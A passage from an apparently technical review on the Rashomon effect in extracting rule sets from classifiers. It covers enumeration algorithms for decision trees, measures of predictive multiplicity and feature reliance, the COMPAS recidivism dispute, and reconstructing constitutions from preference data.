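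| COMPAS (repeat offending) | 6,907 | 12 | 3 seconds | about 265,000 |
| FICO (credit risk) | 10,459 | 17 | 64 minutes | about 81,000 |
| Congressional votes | 435 | 32 | 17 seconds | 1 |

The tolerance was 10% for the first four datasets and 15% for the votes, with λ = 0.01 throughout. A dataset may have no rivals at a given setting, as was the case for the votes. But when Xin and colleagues lowered λ to 0.005 and raised the tolerance to 15%, the set for COMPAS grew to about 10¹² trees, too many to store one by one.

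Analysts often check an extracted rule set by running the extraction again on slightly different data to see whether the same rules come back. Xin and colleagues tried four methods of this general kind, giving each about as much time as TreeFARMS. On Monk2, one that samples trees at random found 488 distinct trees, most of them outside the Rashomon set, while TreeFARMS found over 100 million inside it. Another computed the best tree for many random samples of the data and often returned the same few trees. Getting the same rules every time therefore doesn't show that they are the only ones that fit, because the method may keep finding the same tree among millions.

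### Faster searches

TreeFARMS needs a tolerance before it starts, and a poor guess can produce either too few trees to be useful or billions. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) removes the need to guess by listing trees from best to worst. The algorithm, SORTeD, keeps a sorted list of subtrees for each side of a question and combines the best from each. To find the next tree, it tries moving one place down each list and takes the combination with the lower score. For example, if the left list begins with 0.10 and 0.40 and the right one with 0.10 and 0.32, the best combination scores 0.20, and the next is 0.10 + 0.32 = 0.42, ahead of 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50. The analyst can stop after any number of trees and know that no better tree is missing. SORTeD also saves time on the last two levels of a tree by calculating errors from counts of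 how often pairs of features occur together. On 30 datasets, Arslan and colleagues found it up to two orders of magnitude faster than TreeFARMS at producing the same sets.

Both algorithms are exact, and both slow down sharply as features are added. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm, PRAXIS, that gives up exactness for speed. For each question it considers, PRAXIS quickly builds one decent subtree on each side and drops the question if the two together are over the threshold. This can wrongly rule out a question, because a slower search might have found better subtrees that stay within the threshold. PRAXIS partly makes up for this by searching one side again with a looser limit whenever it finds a better subtree on the other.

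| Dataset | Cases | Features | TreeFARMS | SORTeD | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 65 seconds | 7 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 9 minutes | 11 minutes | 0.8 seconds |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | did not finish | 34 hours | 35 seconds |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | did not finish | did not finish | 40 minutes |

Heile and colleagues compared the methods using trees with up to five questions on any path, a λ of 0.02 and a tolerance of 3%. "Did not finish" means that a method needed more than 90 hours or 200 gigabytes of memory. SORTeD was slower than TreeFARMS on the diabetes data, so it is not always faster.

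Every tree that PRAXIS returns can be checked against the threshold, so the only uncertainty is how many qualifying trees it misses. Heile and colleagues measured its recall, the share of the true Rashomon set that it finds, on 22 datasets where an exact method had finished. Average recall was 1.000 on most of them and never below 0.984. This is enough to show that a rule set has many rivals, but not that every good rule set mentions deception, because one of the missing trees might not mention it.

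Most work has been on trees, but there are methods for other kinds of rule. According to Xin and colleagues, an earlier method by Hara and colleagues produces rule lists or rule sets in order from best to worst, but keeps only one for each collection of conditions, so it finds only a small part of the Rashomon set. Arslan and colleagues also cite work on rule sets by Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024) and work on additive models, which add up a weight for each feature. Heile and colleagues prove that a slightly modified PRAXIS finds the whole Rashomon set for simple rule lists, which are trees where at least one answer to each question leads straight to a verdict.

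### Trees that a complete list leaves out

TreeFARMS, SORTeD and PRAXIS require yes-or-no features, but many morally relevant features come in degrees, such as the number of people an act harms or the probability that it harms them. An analyst has to turn these into questions such as "does it harm more than five people?", and usually picks only a few cut-offs for each feature. The algorithms then list every good tree that uses those cut-offs, but no trees that use other cut-offs.

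*ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) introduced an algorithm that considers every possible cut-off and saves time by exploiting the fact that neighbouring cut-offs treat most cases alike. Suppose the limit is 75, counting each error as one point, and the best tree with a certain cut-off scores 85. Moving the cut-off so that eight cases change sides can lower the score by at most eight, to 77, which is still over the limit, so the algorithm can skip the new cut-off without testing it. If 12 cases change sides, the score might fall to 73, so the algorithm has to test it. On a bicycle-hire dataset with 279 possible cut-offs, the exact version took 23 minutes and SORTeD took 24 hours, while TreeFARMS did not finish. On credit data with 174,581 cut-offs, even the exact version of ArborEnum needed more than 100 hours or 128 gigabytes of memory, but an approximate version finished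 in about a minute. The slowest and most thorough approximate version had an average recall of at least 0.945 on all 20 datasets.

Heile and colleagues tested what a search with only a few cut-offs misses. On eight datasets, they started the search with no cut-offs and added them in stages, tracking the number of good trees, the number of features that appear in at least one good tree, and the number of cases that good trees classify differently. All three kept growing as the cut-offs became finer. Most of the important features appeared early, but on some datasets new ones were still appearing late in the run, and the number of cases classified differently took longer to level off. An analyst who uses only a few cut-offs may therefore conclude that a feature appears in no good rule set, when it would appear in one with a better-placed cut-off.

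A second omission affects yes-or-no features too. Like the worked search, both PRAXIS and ArborEnum skip a question if it has the same answer for all the remaining cases. This is sensible for prediction, since such a question cannot reduce the error, but it leaves out distinctions that are absent from the sample. In the consent example, with no limit on length, seven trees match all 100 verdicts, but they express only five of the eight functions that match. All seven trees make either the solitary walk or harmless deception with consent wrong, though the network might well permit both. An exhaustive list of trees is therefore a poor guide to what the network would do in the missing cases, and the analyst would do better to test the network on them directly.

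### Noise and the size of the Rashomon set

Rudin developed her argument that noise enlarges the Rashomon set with Lesia Semenova and other colleagues. It starts from the fact that noise makes a model's measured error less reliable. If 20% of the recorded outcomes are flipped at random, a model whose true error is e will have an expected measured error of

0.8e + 0.2(1 − e) = 0.2 + 0.6e.

A model that is wrong in 5% of cases will thus appear to be wrong in 23%. Over 100 test cases, the standard deviation of its measured error, which describes how much that error varies between samples, rises from 2.2 to 4.2 percentage points. A complex class contains many models that fit such chance patterns in the sample, so the analyst turns to a simpler class, where a larger share of the models are good.

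Noise can also make more models count as fitting equally well, even when the class of models stays the same. A second model with a true error of 15% will appear wrong in 29% of cases. Noise narrows the gap between the two models from ten points to six, so a tolerance of eight points would separate them on clean data but not on noisy data.

A larger share can still be a smaller number. In the consent example, eight of the 256 functions on three features match all 100 verdicts, or about 3%. With only harm and consent as features, one function in 16 does, or about 6%. The share has doubled, but the function that fits no longer has any alternatives. For real trees, the shares are tiny. Heile and colleagues cite a result by Semenova and colleagues that even large Rashomon sets make up only about 10⁻³⁷% of all possible trees. The share is useful to someone who wants to know whether a simple model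 exists, because it indicates how easy one is to find, but someone who claims to have found the only rule set that fits needs the number.

The first part of the argument no longer applies when the labels are a network's own verdicts. Crowdworkers' mistakes and disagreements may have influenced what the network learned, but a deterministic network's verdicts contain no flipped labels that would make rule sets harder to tell apart. The analyst can also reduce sampling error by collecting more verdicts. The second part still applies, but now because the analyst chooses a simple class so that people can read the rules, whether or not a complex class would predict better.

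That choice can produce rivals even with perfect information. Suppose the consent classifier turns out to follow Rule B, and the analyst has its verdict on all eight combinations, each counted once. Rule B needs four leaves, but the analyst allows only three. No tree that small can match all eight verdicts, and three different rules match seven:

- "Wrong if there is deception" fails on harm without consent.
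- "Wrong if there is harm or deception" fails on harm with consent.
- "Wrong if there is deception or no consent" fails on the solitary walk.

Three rules with quite different moral content have a fidelity of 87.5%, even though this example has no noise and no missing cases. The limit on rule length has the same effect as noise, because it forces every rule to get at least one case wrong but doesn't determine which.

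An analyst can tell whether rivals come from a limit on length or from gaps in the sample by allowing longer rules. In this last example, allowing a fourth leaf removes the tie, since Rule B is then the only function that matches all eight verdicts. With the original 100 cases, allowing more leaves adds rivals. Rule A is the only function that matches every verdict with two leaves, but there are two such functions with three leaves, four with four, and five with five. If allowing longer rules produces more rivals, the analyst needs more cases.

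## Measuring how far the rival rule sets differ

An analyst needs to know how far the members of a Rashomon set differ, both in their verdicts and in the features they rely on. Even a million members are harmless if they all give nearly the same verdicts for nearly the same reasons. One of the five trees in the worked search, for example, was only a longer version of Rule A (wrong without consent). But if one member depends on consent and another ignores it, the difference is a serious problem even in a set of two.

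### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, introduced two measures of how far verdicts differ. The analyst chooses one model, normally the one with the least error, and compares it with every rival within the tolerance ε:

ambiguity = share of cases on which at least one rival disagrees with the chosen model

discrepancy = largest share of cases on which any single rival disagrees with the chosen model

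Ambiguity is the number of cases whose verdict depends on which model the analyst picks. Discrepancy is the largest number of verdicts that could change if the analyst replaced the chosen model with one rival.

In the consent example, let Rule A be the chosen model. It matches all 100 verdicts, so the tolerance is the number of cases a rival may get wrong.

| Cases a rival may get wrong | Kinds of act in dispute | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
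|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | deception alone | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | deception alone, harm with consent | 15% | 10% |
| 15 | deception alone, harm with consent, harm alone | 30% | 15% |

At a tolerance of ten cases, no single rival can misclassify both the deception-alone cases and the harm-with-consent cases, so ambiguity reaches 15% while discrepancy stays at 10%. Two rivals can still disagree with each other on 15 cases, but discrepancy measures only disagreement with the chosen model.

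The zeros in the first row are misleading, because Marx and colleagues' measures count only cases in the sample, and Rules A and B disagree on the three combinations missing from it. If each of the eight combinations counted once, ambiguity and discrepancy would both be 3/8, or 37.5%. An analyst doesn't need the network's verdicts to compare rule sets, and so can calculate both measures on any collection of described cases, including kinds missing from the sample.

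High fidelity does limit discrepancy on the sample. Marx and colleagues prove that

discrepancy ≤ 2 × (error of the chosen model) + ε.

When there are only two possible verdicts and two rule sets disagree on a case, one of them must also disagree with the classifier. The rate at which they disagree with each other therefore cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. If a rule set has 98% fidelity, its error rate is 2%, and a rival within a tolerance of one percentage point has an error rate of at most 3%, so the discrepancy is at most 2% + 3% = 5%.

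Ambiguity can reach 100% even when discrepancy is low. Suppose a rule set matches 100 verdicts and the analyst also allows versions of it that make an exception for any one case. At a tolerance of 1%, each rival changes one verdict, so discrepancy is 1%. But every case is the exception in some rival, so ambiguity is 100%. An analyst who allows arbitrary exceptions will find almost every verdict ambiguous, mainly because of the class of rules rather than the network.

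Disagreement can also be severe when the rules are simple. Marx and colleagues give an example with two features and 25 cases of each combination, where the right answer is "yes" if exactly one feature is present. A linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each feature and compares the total with a threshold, must get at least one combination wrong. The four best classifiers each get a different combination wrong and the other 75 cases right. Any two of them disagree on 50 cases, the most the formula allows, and ambiguity is 100%.

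### Which features every rival needs

Rivals can agree on most verdicts and still rely on different features. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure reliance by scrambling a feature: they replace its value in each case with one drawn at random from the other cases, leaving everything else unchanged. Then

model reliance = error with the feature scrambled / error without scrambling.

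A value of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature, and a value of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the model's error. The lowest and highest values in the Rashomon set give the range of the feature's importance. If the range starts at 1, at least one good model does not rely on the feature, whereas a range that starts well above 1 means that every good model in the class does.

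Rules A and B make no errors on the 100 cases, so the ratio would require dividing by zero. The increase in error, in percentage points, can replace it. Half the cases involve consent. If the scrambled consent values are drawn from the whole sample, Rule A's verdict therefore reverses half the time, and its error rises from 0 to 50%. Rule B (wrong with deception, or with harm and no consent) has a verdict that depends on consent only in the 25 cases of harm without deception, so its error rises to 12.5%.

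| Scrambled feature | Increase for Rule A | Increase for Rule B | Range across the eight perfect functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 to 50 |
| Deception | 0 | 20.75 | 0 to 20.75 |
| Harm | 0 | 6.75 | 0 to 6.75 |

Rules A and B lie at opposite ends of all three ranges. Deception is the most important feature in Rule B and has no importance in Rule A. Only the range for consent is entirely above zero, so consent is the one feature that all eight functions depend on.

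Whether all the rivals use consent depends on the tolerance. A function that matches at least 95 cases must get both harm alone (15 cases, wrong) and harm with consent (10 cases, permissible) right. These differ only in consent, so the function has to use it. At a tolerance of ten cases, a function can ignore consent. For example, "wrong if and only if there is harm or deception" matches 90 verdicts and fails only on harm with consent. An analyst who reports that every good rule set uses consent therefore needs to state the tolerance.

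Marx and colleagues recommend calculating ambiguity and discrepancy for every tolerance and plotting the results. For analysts who need a single tolerance, they suggest one wide enough that the set probably includes the model that will do best on new cases. For example, a fidelity of 95% measured on 400 random cases has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 400), or about 1.1 percentage points, so a tolerance of half a point could exclude rule sets that would do better on the next 400 cases.

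Scrambling can produce impossible cases, such as a child with forty years of work experience. Fisher and colleagues therefore also define a conditional version, which swaps a feature's values only between cases that match on every other feature. In the consent example, the only matching cases with different values of consent are the 25 acts of harm without deception. Redrawing consent within that group adds 12 points to the error of all eight perfect functions, while the same procedure for deception or harm adds nothing, so Rules A and B now look identical. The conditional version avoids impossible cases, but it also leaves out deception with consent, which is possible but missing from the sample. Ordinary scrambling is more useful here for finding out how far rivals differ.

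### Ambiguity in recidivism prediction

Marx and colleagues applied their measures to eight American datasets on recidivism, which record whether defendants were arrested again or failed to appear in court. They used linear classifiers and exact search. To measure discrepancy, they looked for the classifier within the tolerance that disagreed most with the best one. To measure ambiguity, they found the most accurate classifier that reversed each person's prediction, then counted how many of these classifiers fell within the tolerance.

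One dataset came from records of COMPAS, commercial software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. At a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. The best classifier was wrong in 32.7% of the training cases, so the formula would have allowed a discrepancy of up to 66.4%. In the rival that changed the most predictions, a misdemeanour charge also counted for much more, lowering the score by 7.5 points compared with 0.2 in the best classifier. Across the eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%, so the existence of rivals does not by itself show how many people they affect.

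A less thorough search found far less disagreement. Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 classifiers on the same COMPAS data by a standard method, varying only the penalties on the weights, and measured an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. Disagreement among a handful of alternative extractions therefore proves that rivals disagree, but if the handful agree, a more thorough search could still find rivals that don't.

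Disagreement can also be concentrated in certain kinds of case. In a dataset on violent reoffending, Marx and colleagues found an ambiguity of 72.9% for African-American defendants and 37.2% for white defendants. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends the measures to models that estimate a probability. For rearrest, it reports an ambiguity of 98% for Hispanic people, 49% for white people and 39% for African Americans. Ambiguity was higher for African Americans than for white people in the first study but lower in the second, possibly because the studies used different outcomes and kinds of prediction.

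Averages can hide the same kind of concentration in moral rules. In the consent example, ambiguity is 15% at a tolerance of ten cases, and the disputed cases are all the acts of deception alone and all the acts of harm with consent. The rival rule sets agree on every other act in the sample, so listing the disputed kinds of act is more informative than giving the percentage.

### The dispute over COMPAS

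The COMPAS formula is secret, so outsiders have tried to work out what it depends on from the scores COMPAS gave to defendants in Broward County, Florida. People have long argued about what such an approximation can reveal.

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published by the news organisation ProPublica in 2016, fitted a logistic regression to the COMPAS scores of 6,172 defendants. A logistic regression adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability, in this case the probability that COMPAS rated a defendant as medium or high risk instead of low. The features were race, sex, age band, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the defendant reoffended within two years.

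The weight for being black was 0.477. For a white man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and does not reoffend, the total is −1.526, which gives a probability of a higher score of 1 / (1 + e^1.526) = 17.9%. Adding 0.477 to the total raises the probability to 25.9%, which is 1.45 times as high. This is the source of ProPublica's widely quoted finding that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score, other things being equal. For the violence score, the figure was 77%. ProPublica concluded in its news story that criminal history, reoffending, age and sex did not explain the racial disparity. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, disputed the analysis.

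*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) estimates how much age alone contributes to a COMPAS score. According to the documentation, COMPAS combines a defendant's age, age at first arrest and several subscales based on a questionnaire. Only the two ages can lower the score. If the data include people of most ages with a first arrest and the lowest possible subscales, the lowest score at each age shows the contribution of age alone.

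The documentation implied that these lowest scores would lie on a straight line, but they followed a curve. The general risk score fell by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33, by 0.032 a year from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 after that. Rudin and colleagues subtracted this curve from the scores and used several methods to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. Leaving out race raised the typical error only slightly, from 0.562 to 0.572 for a linear model and from 0.506 to 0.520 for boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. The researchers inferred that COMPAS depended at most weakly on race once age and criminal history were taken into account.

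They explain ProPublica's result by arguing that black defendants in the county tended to be younger, so a regression that misrepresents the effect of age may attribute some of it to race. They also argue that an accurate model that uses race does not prove that COMPAS does, since they could build an almost equally accurate model without race. This objection relies on the Rashomon effect, which also means that an accurate model without race does not prove that COMPAS is independent of race.

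Rudin and colleagues criticize ProPublica for using a linear term for age, but ProPublica's published table has three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). The regression still treats a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age, although age alone accounts for a difference of about 0.74 points between their scores on Rudin and colleagues' curve. If black defendants within a band are younger on average, the weight for race could still absorb part of that difference.

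Rudin and colleagues' inference also has a weakness, because a noticeable effect of race may change the average error only slightly. Suppose two equally large groups differ by 0.2 points purely because of race. A model without race would predict the midpoint and be off by an extra 0.1 for everyone, which adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the mean squared error. A typical error of 0.562 would then rise to √(0.562² + 0.01) = 0.571, almost exactly the increase they found for the linear model. A gap of 0.2 points is as large as the effect of three and a half years of age on a young defendant's score. The near-tie therefore does not rule out an effect of this size.

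Missing data make both analyses harder to interpret. Rudin and colleagues had none of the 22 questionnaire items on education, work and substance abuse, which they expected to be highly correlated with race. They acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their reconstruction.

Fisher and colleagues calculated ranges of reliance on features for the violence score, rather than picking one approximation of it. They compared a flexible class of models on data about black and white defendants, with a tolerance of 10% of the error. Reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, so some good approximations ignore both entirely, while in others scrambling them raises the error by as much as 56%. Reliance on age, prior offences and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61, so no good approximation in the class can do without these three features.

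This supports a limited conclusion about COMPAS better than either single model does, but only if at least one good model in the class relies on these features as much as COMPAS relies on them or on unmeasured stand-ins for them. Fisher and colleagues note that COMPAS does not use race explicitly, so any reliance on it would have to be through such stand-ins. Rudin co-wrote both studies, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

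*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) states that ProPublica's findings "were not validated", citing Rudin and colleagues and two other replies. That is too sweeping if it includes ProPublica's comparison of error rates, which does not depend on the regression. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, ProPublica found that COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Rudin and colleagues object to treating this as evidence of bias, because a model based only on age would look just as unfair by the same measure. They dispute the meaning of the difference, which could exist whether or not COMPAS relies on race.

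An analyst could investigate such a question with a moral classifier by submitting two cases that differ in a single feature. Nobody outside the company could do this with COMPAS.

### When the network is one of many

So far, the rules have varied while the network stayed fixed, but the same training could have produced many other networks. D'Amour and his colleagues called this problem underspecification in their study of retrained models, first released in 2020. Their medical imaging models differed in sensitivity to the type of camera, and their clinical risk models differed in sensitivity to physicians' behaviour.

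Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) provide more recent evidence in *Rashomon in the Streets* about which features retrained models rely on. They trained models on 2,131 driving scenes, each described by the positions and movements of the objects in it, to predict the car's action, such as steering left while driving slowly. They trained 100 sets of boosted trees on pairs of objects and 116 neural networks on whole scenes, and kept the models that performed at least 95% as well as the best of their kind. They then used a standard attribution method to rank the features by their influence on each model's answer.

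Spieker and colleagues compared these rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the models rank the features identically and close to 0 if their rankings are unrelated.

| Kind of model | Models kept | W, all predictions | W, correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 100 of 100 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Neural networks | 32 of 116 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

For m models, W corresponds to an average correlation of (mW − 1) / (m − 1) between pairs of rankings. Over all predictions, this correlation is about 0.31 for the trees and 0.04 for the networks, so one network's ranking of the features is almost useless for predicting another's.

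The networks may not agree more when they are right, even though W is higher for their correct predictions. W tends to be larger when it compares fewer models, and unrelated rankings from just two models give an average of 0.5, so W could rise simply because only a few networks were right about a scene. Another of Spieker and colleagues' measures, which compares only which features are among the most influential, showed less agreement between networks on correct predictions than on all predictions.

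W also depends on the order of more than 40 features, many of which hardly matter. The trees' rankings agreed much more closely on the most influential features, with scores of 0.6 to 0.9 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This result is more relevant to rule extraction because a short rule set includes only a few features. It is encouraging for the trees, but the networks' agreement fell quickly after the first feature.

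Spieker and colleagues could not tell whether the models had found different good reasons or some had picked up accidental patterns. A pedestrian on a crossing and a ball rolling into the road, for example, are both good reasons to stop. The same uncertainty arises in the consent example, because the 30 acts of harm with deception also lack consent. One network might classify them as wrong because of the deception and another because of the missing consent.

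Extracting different rule sets from two networks therefore does not necessarily mean that the extraction was faulty. Two networks could learn the same 100 verdicts, with one following Rule A and the other Rule B, and each extraction could be correct for its own network. To support a claim about what crowdworkers' judgments teach a network, the analyst has to retrain the network several times and extract rules from each copy. A claim about one particular network, such as Delphi, does not require this retraining.

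Combining the copies does not solve the problem. D'Amour reports that an average of several models can do worse on a stress test than the best of them when the models vary widely. The combined model may also follow a rule that none of the copies follows. Suppose three networks agree on the 100 cases, but each permits a different one of the three missing combinations and classifies the other two as wrong. A majority vote would classify all three as wrong, which none of the networks does.

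## Rules written in words and how they are read

Once an analyst has marked the features of a case, a decision tree gives the same verdict no matter who applies it. Rules in ordinary language, such as "do not deceive people", are different. Someone or something has to judge whether each principle applies to the case and what follows when two principles conflict. This is the job of the executor, which may be a language model, a majority vote or a decision tree. A list of principles therefore has a fidelity only in combination with an executor. If E(r, x) is the verdict that executor E returns on case x when it applies the principles r, then

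fidelity(r, E) = (number of cases with E(r, xᵢ) = g(xᵢ)) / N,

where g is the classifier. Fidelity can change when E changes, even if every word of r stays the same.

### Three principles, four executors

Suppose an analyst sums up the consent classifier in three principles:

- It is wrong to harm someone.
- It is permissible to do what the person affected has consented to.
- It is wrong to deceive someone.

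Each principle casts a vote only on the acts it applies to. A majority vote counts these votes and needs another rule to break ties. A priority vote ranks the principles and follows the highest-ranked one that applies.

| Executor | Verdicts matched (of 100) | Harm with consent | Deception with consent | All three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority: consent, harm, deception | 100 | permissible | permissible | permissible |
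| Majority, ties permissible | 100 | permissible | permissible | wrong |
| Majority, ties wrong | 90 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Priority: harm, consent, deception | 90 | wrong | permissible | wrong |

The same three sentences have a fidelity of 100% or 90%, and nothing in their wording determines which.

The two executors that match every verdict still return different verdicts on acts that combine harm, consent and deception. Suppose a tattooist lies about her training and leaves a scar on a customer who asked for the tattoo. The principles about harm and deception count against the act and only the one about consent counts for it, so the majority vote returns "wrong", while the priority vote returns "permissible". Many readers would object that consent obtained by a lie is not consent. In that case the second principle does not apply, and both executors return "wrong". The verdict depends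 on how the executor combines the principles and on how someone interprets the word "consented". None of the principles applies to the solitary walk, so every executor needs a default verdict that the list does not supply.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same problem with a chatbot user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. A good answer should be accurate, refer the user to experts and reduce anxiety, but people who rank these aims differently will prefer different answers.

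### Inverse Constitutional AI

In Constitutional AI, a method proposed by Anthropic, a language model criticises and revises answers using a list of written principles called a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from a set of judgments and looks for a constitution that enables a language model to reproduce them.

The judgments in these datasets are preferences between two chatbot answers, and only some concern moral matters. AlpacaEval covers general instructions, Chatbot Arena contains whatever its users chose to ask, and PRISM includes conversations on value-based and controversial topics. The scores measure accuracy because the preferences come from people. If an analyst ran the same procedure on a moral classifier's choices, the scores would measure fidelity.

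Given the original preferences p_o and a language model M, the objective is to find the constitution c that maximises

agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), with at most n principles in c,

where p_M(c) stands for the preferences that M returns when prompted with c. Since the executor M is part of the formula, the best constitution for one model need not be the best for another. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Generate: a language model receives one pair of answers, along with the preferred one, and proposes principles that would explain the preference. By default it does this twice, and one of the two prompts asks for bad traits that might explain the choice.
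2. Cluster: an embedding model converts each principle into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and the algorithm groups principles with similar numbers.
3. Sample: the algorithm keeps one principle from each group at random.
4. Test: a language model goes through the pairs and marks whether each principle favours the first answer, favours the second or is not relevant.
5. Filter: the algorithm drops principles that do not help, as well as those relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top n, usually five.

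A language model then reads the finished constitution and chooses between the answers in each pair. Its prompt includes an instruction to choose at random if no principle applies, but none for resolving conflicts between principles.

Findeis and colleagues first tried this on artificial data whose principles they knew. One dataset favoured cats over dogs, green over blue and lemon ice cream over raspberry, with ten pairs for each preference. Another favoured truthful, helpful and polite answers, and a third reversed the labels of the second. The table shows average agreement with the labels over six runs with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

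| Dataset | No constitution | Extracted constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Cats, green, lemon | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Truthful, helpful, polite | 100% | 92.2% |
| The same with labels reversed | 0% | 84.4% |

The rise from 0% to 84.4% shows that the words of a constitution can strongly influence the verdicts. But the scores are weak evidence of how well a constitution predicts verdicts on new pairs, because they come from the same 30 pairs that produced the constitutions.

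One result does not fit the stated principles. The best constitution for the first dataset matched 29 of the 30 labels, yet it favours blue and does not mention green. If the labels favoured green, a model that followed this constitution would have got all ten colour pairs wrong. The labels probably favoured blue, since the generation prompts list the preferred item first for pets and ice cream, and list blue before green. If they favoured green, the model must have ignored the constitution on almost every colour pair. The score alone is not enough to tell which happened.

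On real preferences, much of the agreement may not come from the constitution. GPT-4o matched 72.6% of people's choices on new AlpacaEval pairs without a constitution and 68.5% with one. Likewise, a language model that already reproduces most ordinary moral judgments might match the verdicts of a moral classifier such as Delphi under many different lists of principles, so an analyst should also score the language model without a list.

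When Findeis and colleagues reversed the AlpacaEval labels, the constitutions raised GPT-4o's agreement with them from 26.9% to 66.4%. The same constitutions raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's agreement only from 35.9% to 39.5%. In another test on reversed labels, a single constitution scored 70.0% with GPT-4o, 59.7% with Claude 3 Haiku and 58.9% with Claude 3 Opus. This comparison favours GPT-4o, because Findeis and colleagues had picked the constitution that worked best on GPT-4o's training data. The largest gap is also only about seven of the 65 test pairs.

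Findeis and colleagues describe a constitution as a "lossy", non-unique compression of the data and cite Breiman's Rashomon effect. They warn that a principle may reconstruct people's choices well even if nobody used it to make them. Such a principle can still be worth knowing about. In a large sample from Chatbot Arena, the principle of selecting the overly lengthy answer applied to 97.1% of the data and matched the annotators' choices 57.1% of the time. Training a model on those preferences may teach it to be long-winded, whether or not the annotators wanted long answers. But if a constitution doesn't contain a harmful principle, that is weak evidence that the data are free of it, since the algorithm might have returned a different constitution that did.

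### Discoverer, annotator and executor

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much the executor matters. They divide the work into three roles:

- The discoverer proposes principles on the basis of labelled pairs.
- The annotator applies each principle to each pair and marks answer A, answer B or "not applicable".
- The executor turns the principles into a single choice.

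The researchers paired three datasets (AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM) with six language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1), giving 18 combinations. For each combination, they built a constitution of 30 principles by repeatedly adding whichever candidate most improved a majority vote on the training data. They then applied the constitution to new pairs of answers with five executors. The language-model judge reads the constitution and both answers and replies "A" or "B". The other executors combine the annotator's marks by explicit rules. For example, the priority vote follows the applicable principle that was most accurate in training.

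The table gives averages over the 18 combinations. "Refined" means an improved set of principles that Clifford and colleagues produced with their ICAI+ method.

| Executor | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, refined | Agreement with judge, original | Agreement with judge, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
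| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Boosted trees | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

With the original principles, the judge and the majority vote agreed on 73.4% of pairs and disagreed on 26.6%, although the judge was only 3.8 points more accurate. The judge alone was right on (26.6 + 3.8) / 2 = 15.2% of pairs and the majority vote alone on 11.4%, by the same arithmetic as for the promoter network and its tree.

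Clifford and colleagues suggest that the judge is more accurate because it can fill gaps in the constitution with its own criteria and preferences. Filling them this way also makes the constitution a poorer explanation of the judge's choices.

Limiting the number of leaves in a decision tree discourages rules that add up considerations, and the limit matters far more when there are many principles. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least 2^((d − 1)/2) leaves to reproduce a majority vote among an odd number d of principles. For 29 principles, that is 16,384 leaves, while a priority vote needs only 59. A short tree may therefore make a classifier that weighs consent against harm appear to rank one above the other, which is a different moral outlook.

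### Readers who disagree about one principle

Models can also disagree about a single principle, before an executor combines it with others. Clifford and colleagues had all six models annotate the same pairs with the same principles. When two models both marked a principle as applicable, they agreed on which answer it favoured in 72.2% of cases with the original principles and 73.0% with the refined ones. (The study's introduction gives 73.0% for the original principles, unlike its detailed results.) When one model repeated the task with the original principles, its votes agreed across runs 80.5% of the time.

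Two runs of the same model disagreed on 19.5% of votes and two different models on 27.8%, so much of the disagreement was inconsistency within one model, and differences between models added only about eight points. The weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, accounts for part of that increase. It agreed with the other five models on an average of about 66% of votes, while they agreed with one another on about 75%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3.1 agreed on 79.9%, almost as often as a model agreed with itself. Stronger models may therefore read principles more alike than the overall average suggests, though even one model's readings varied considerably between runs.

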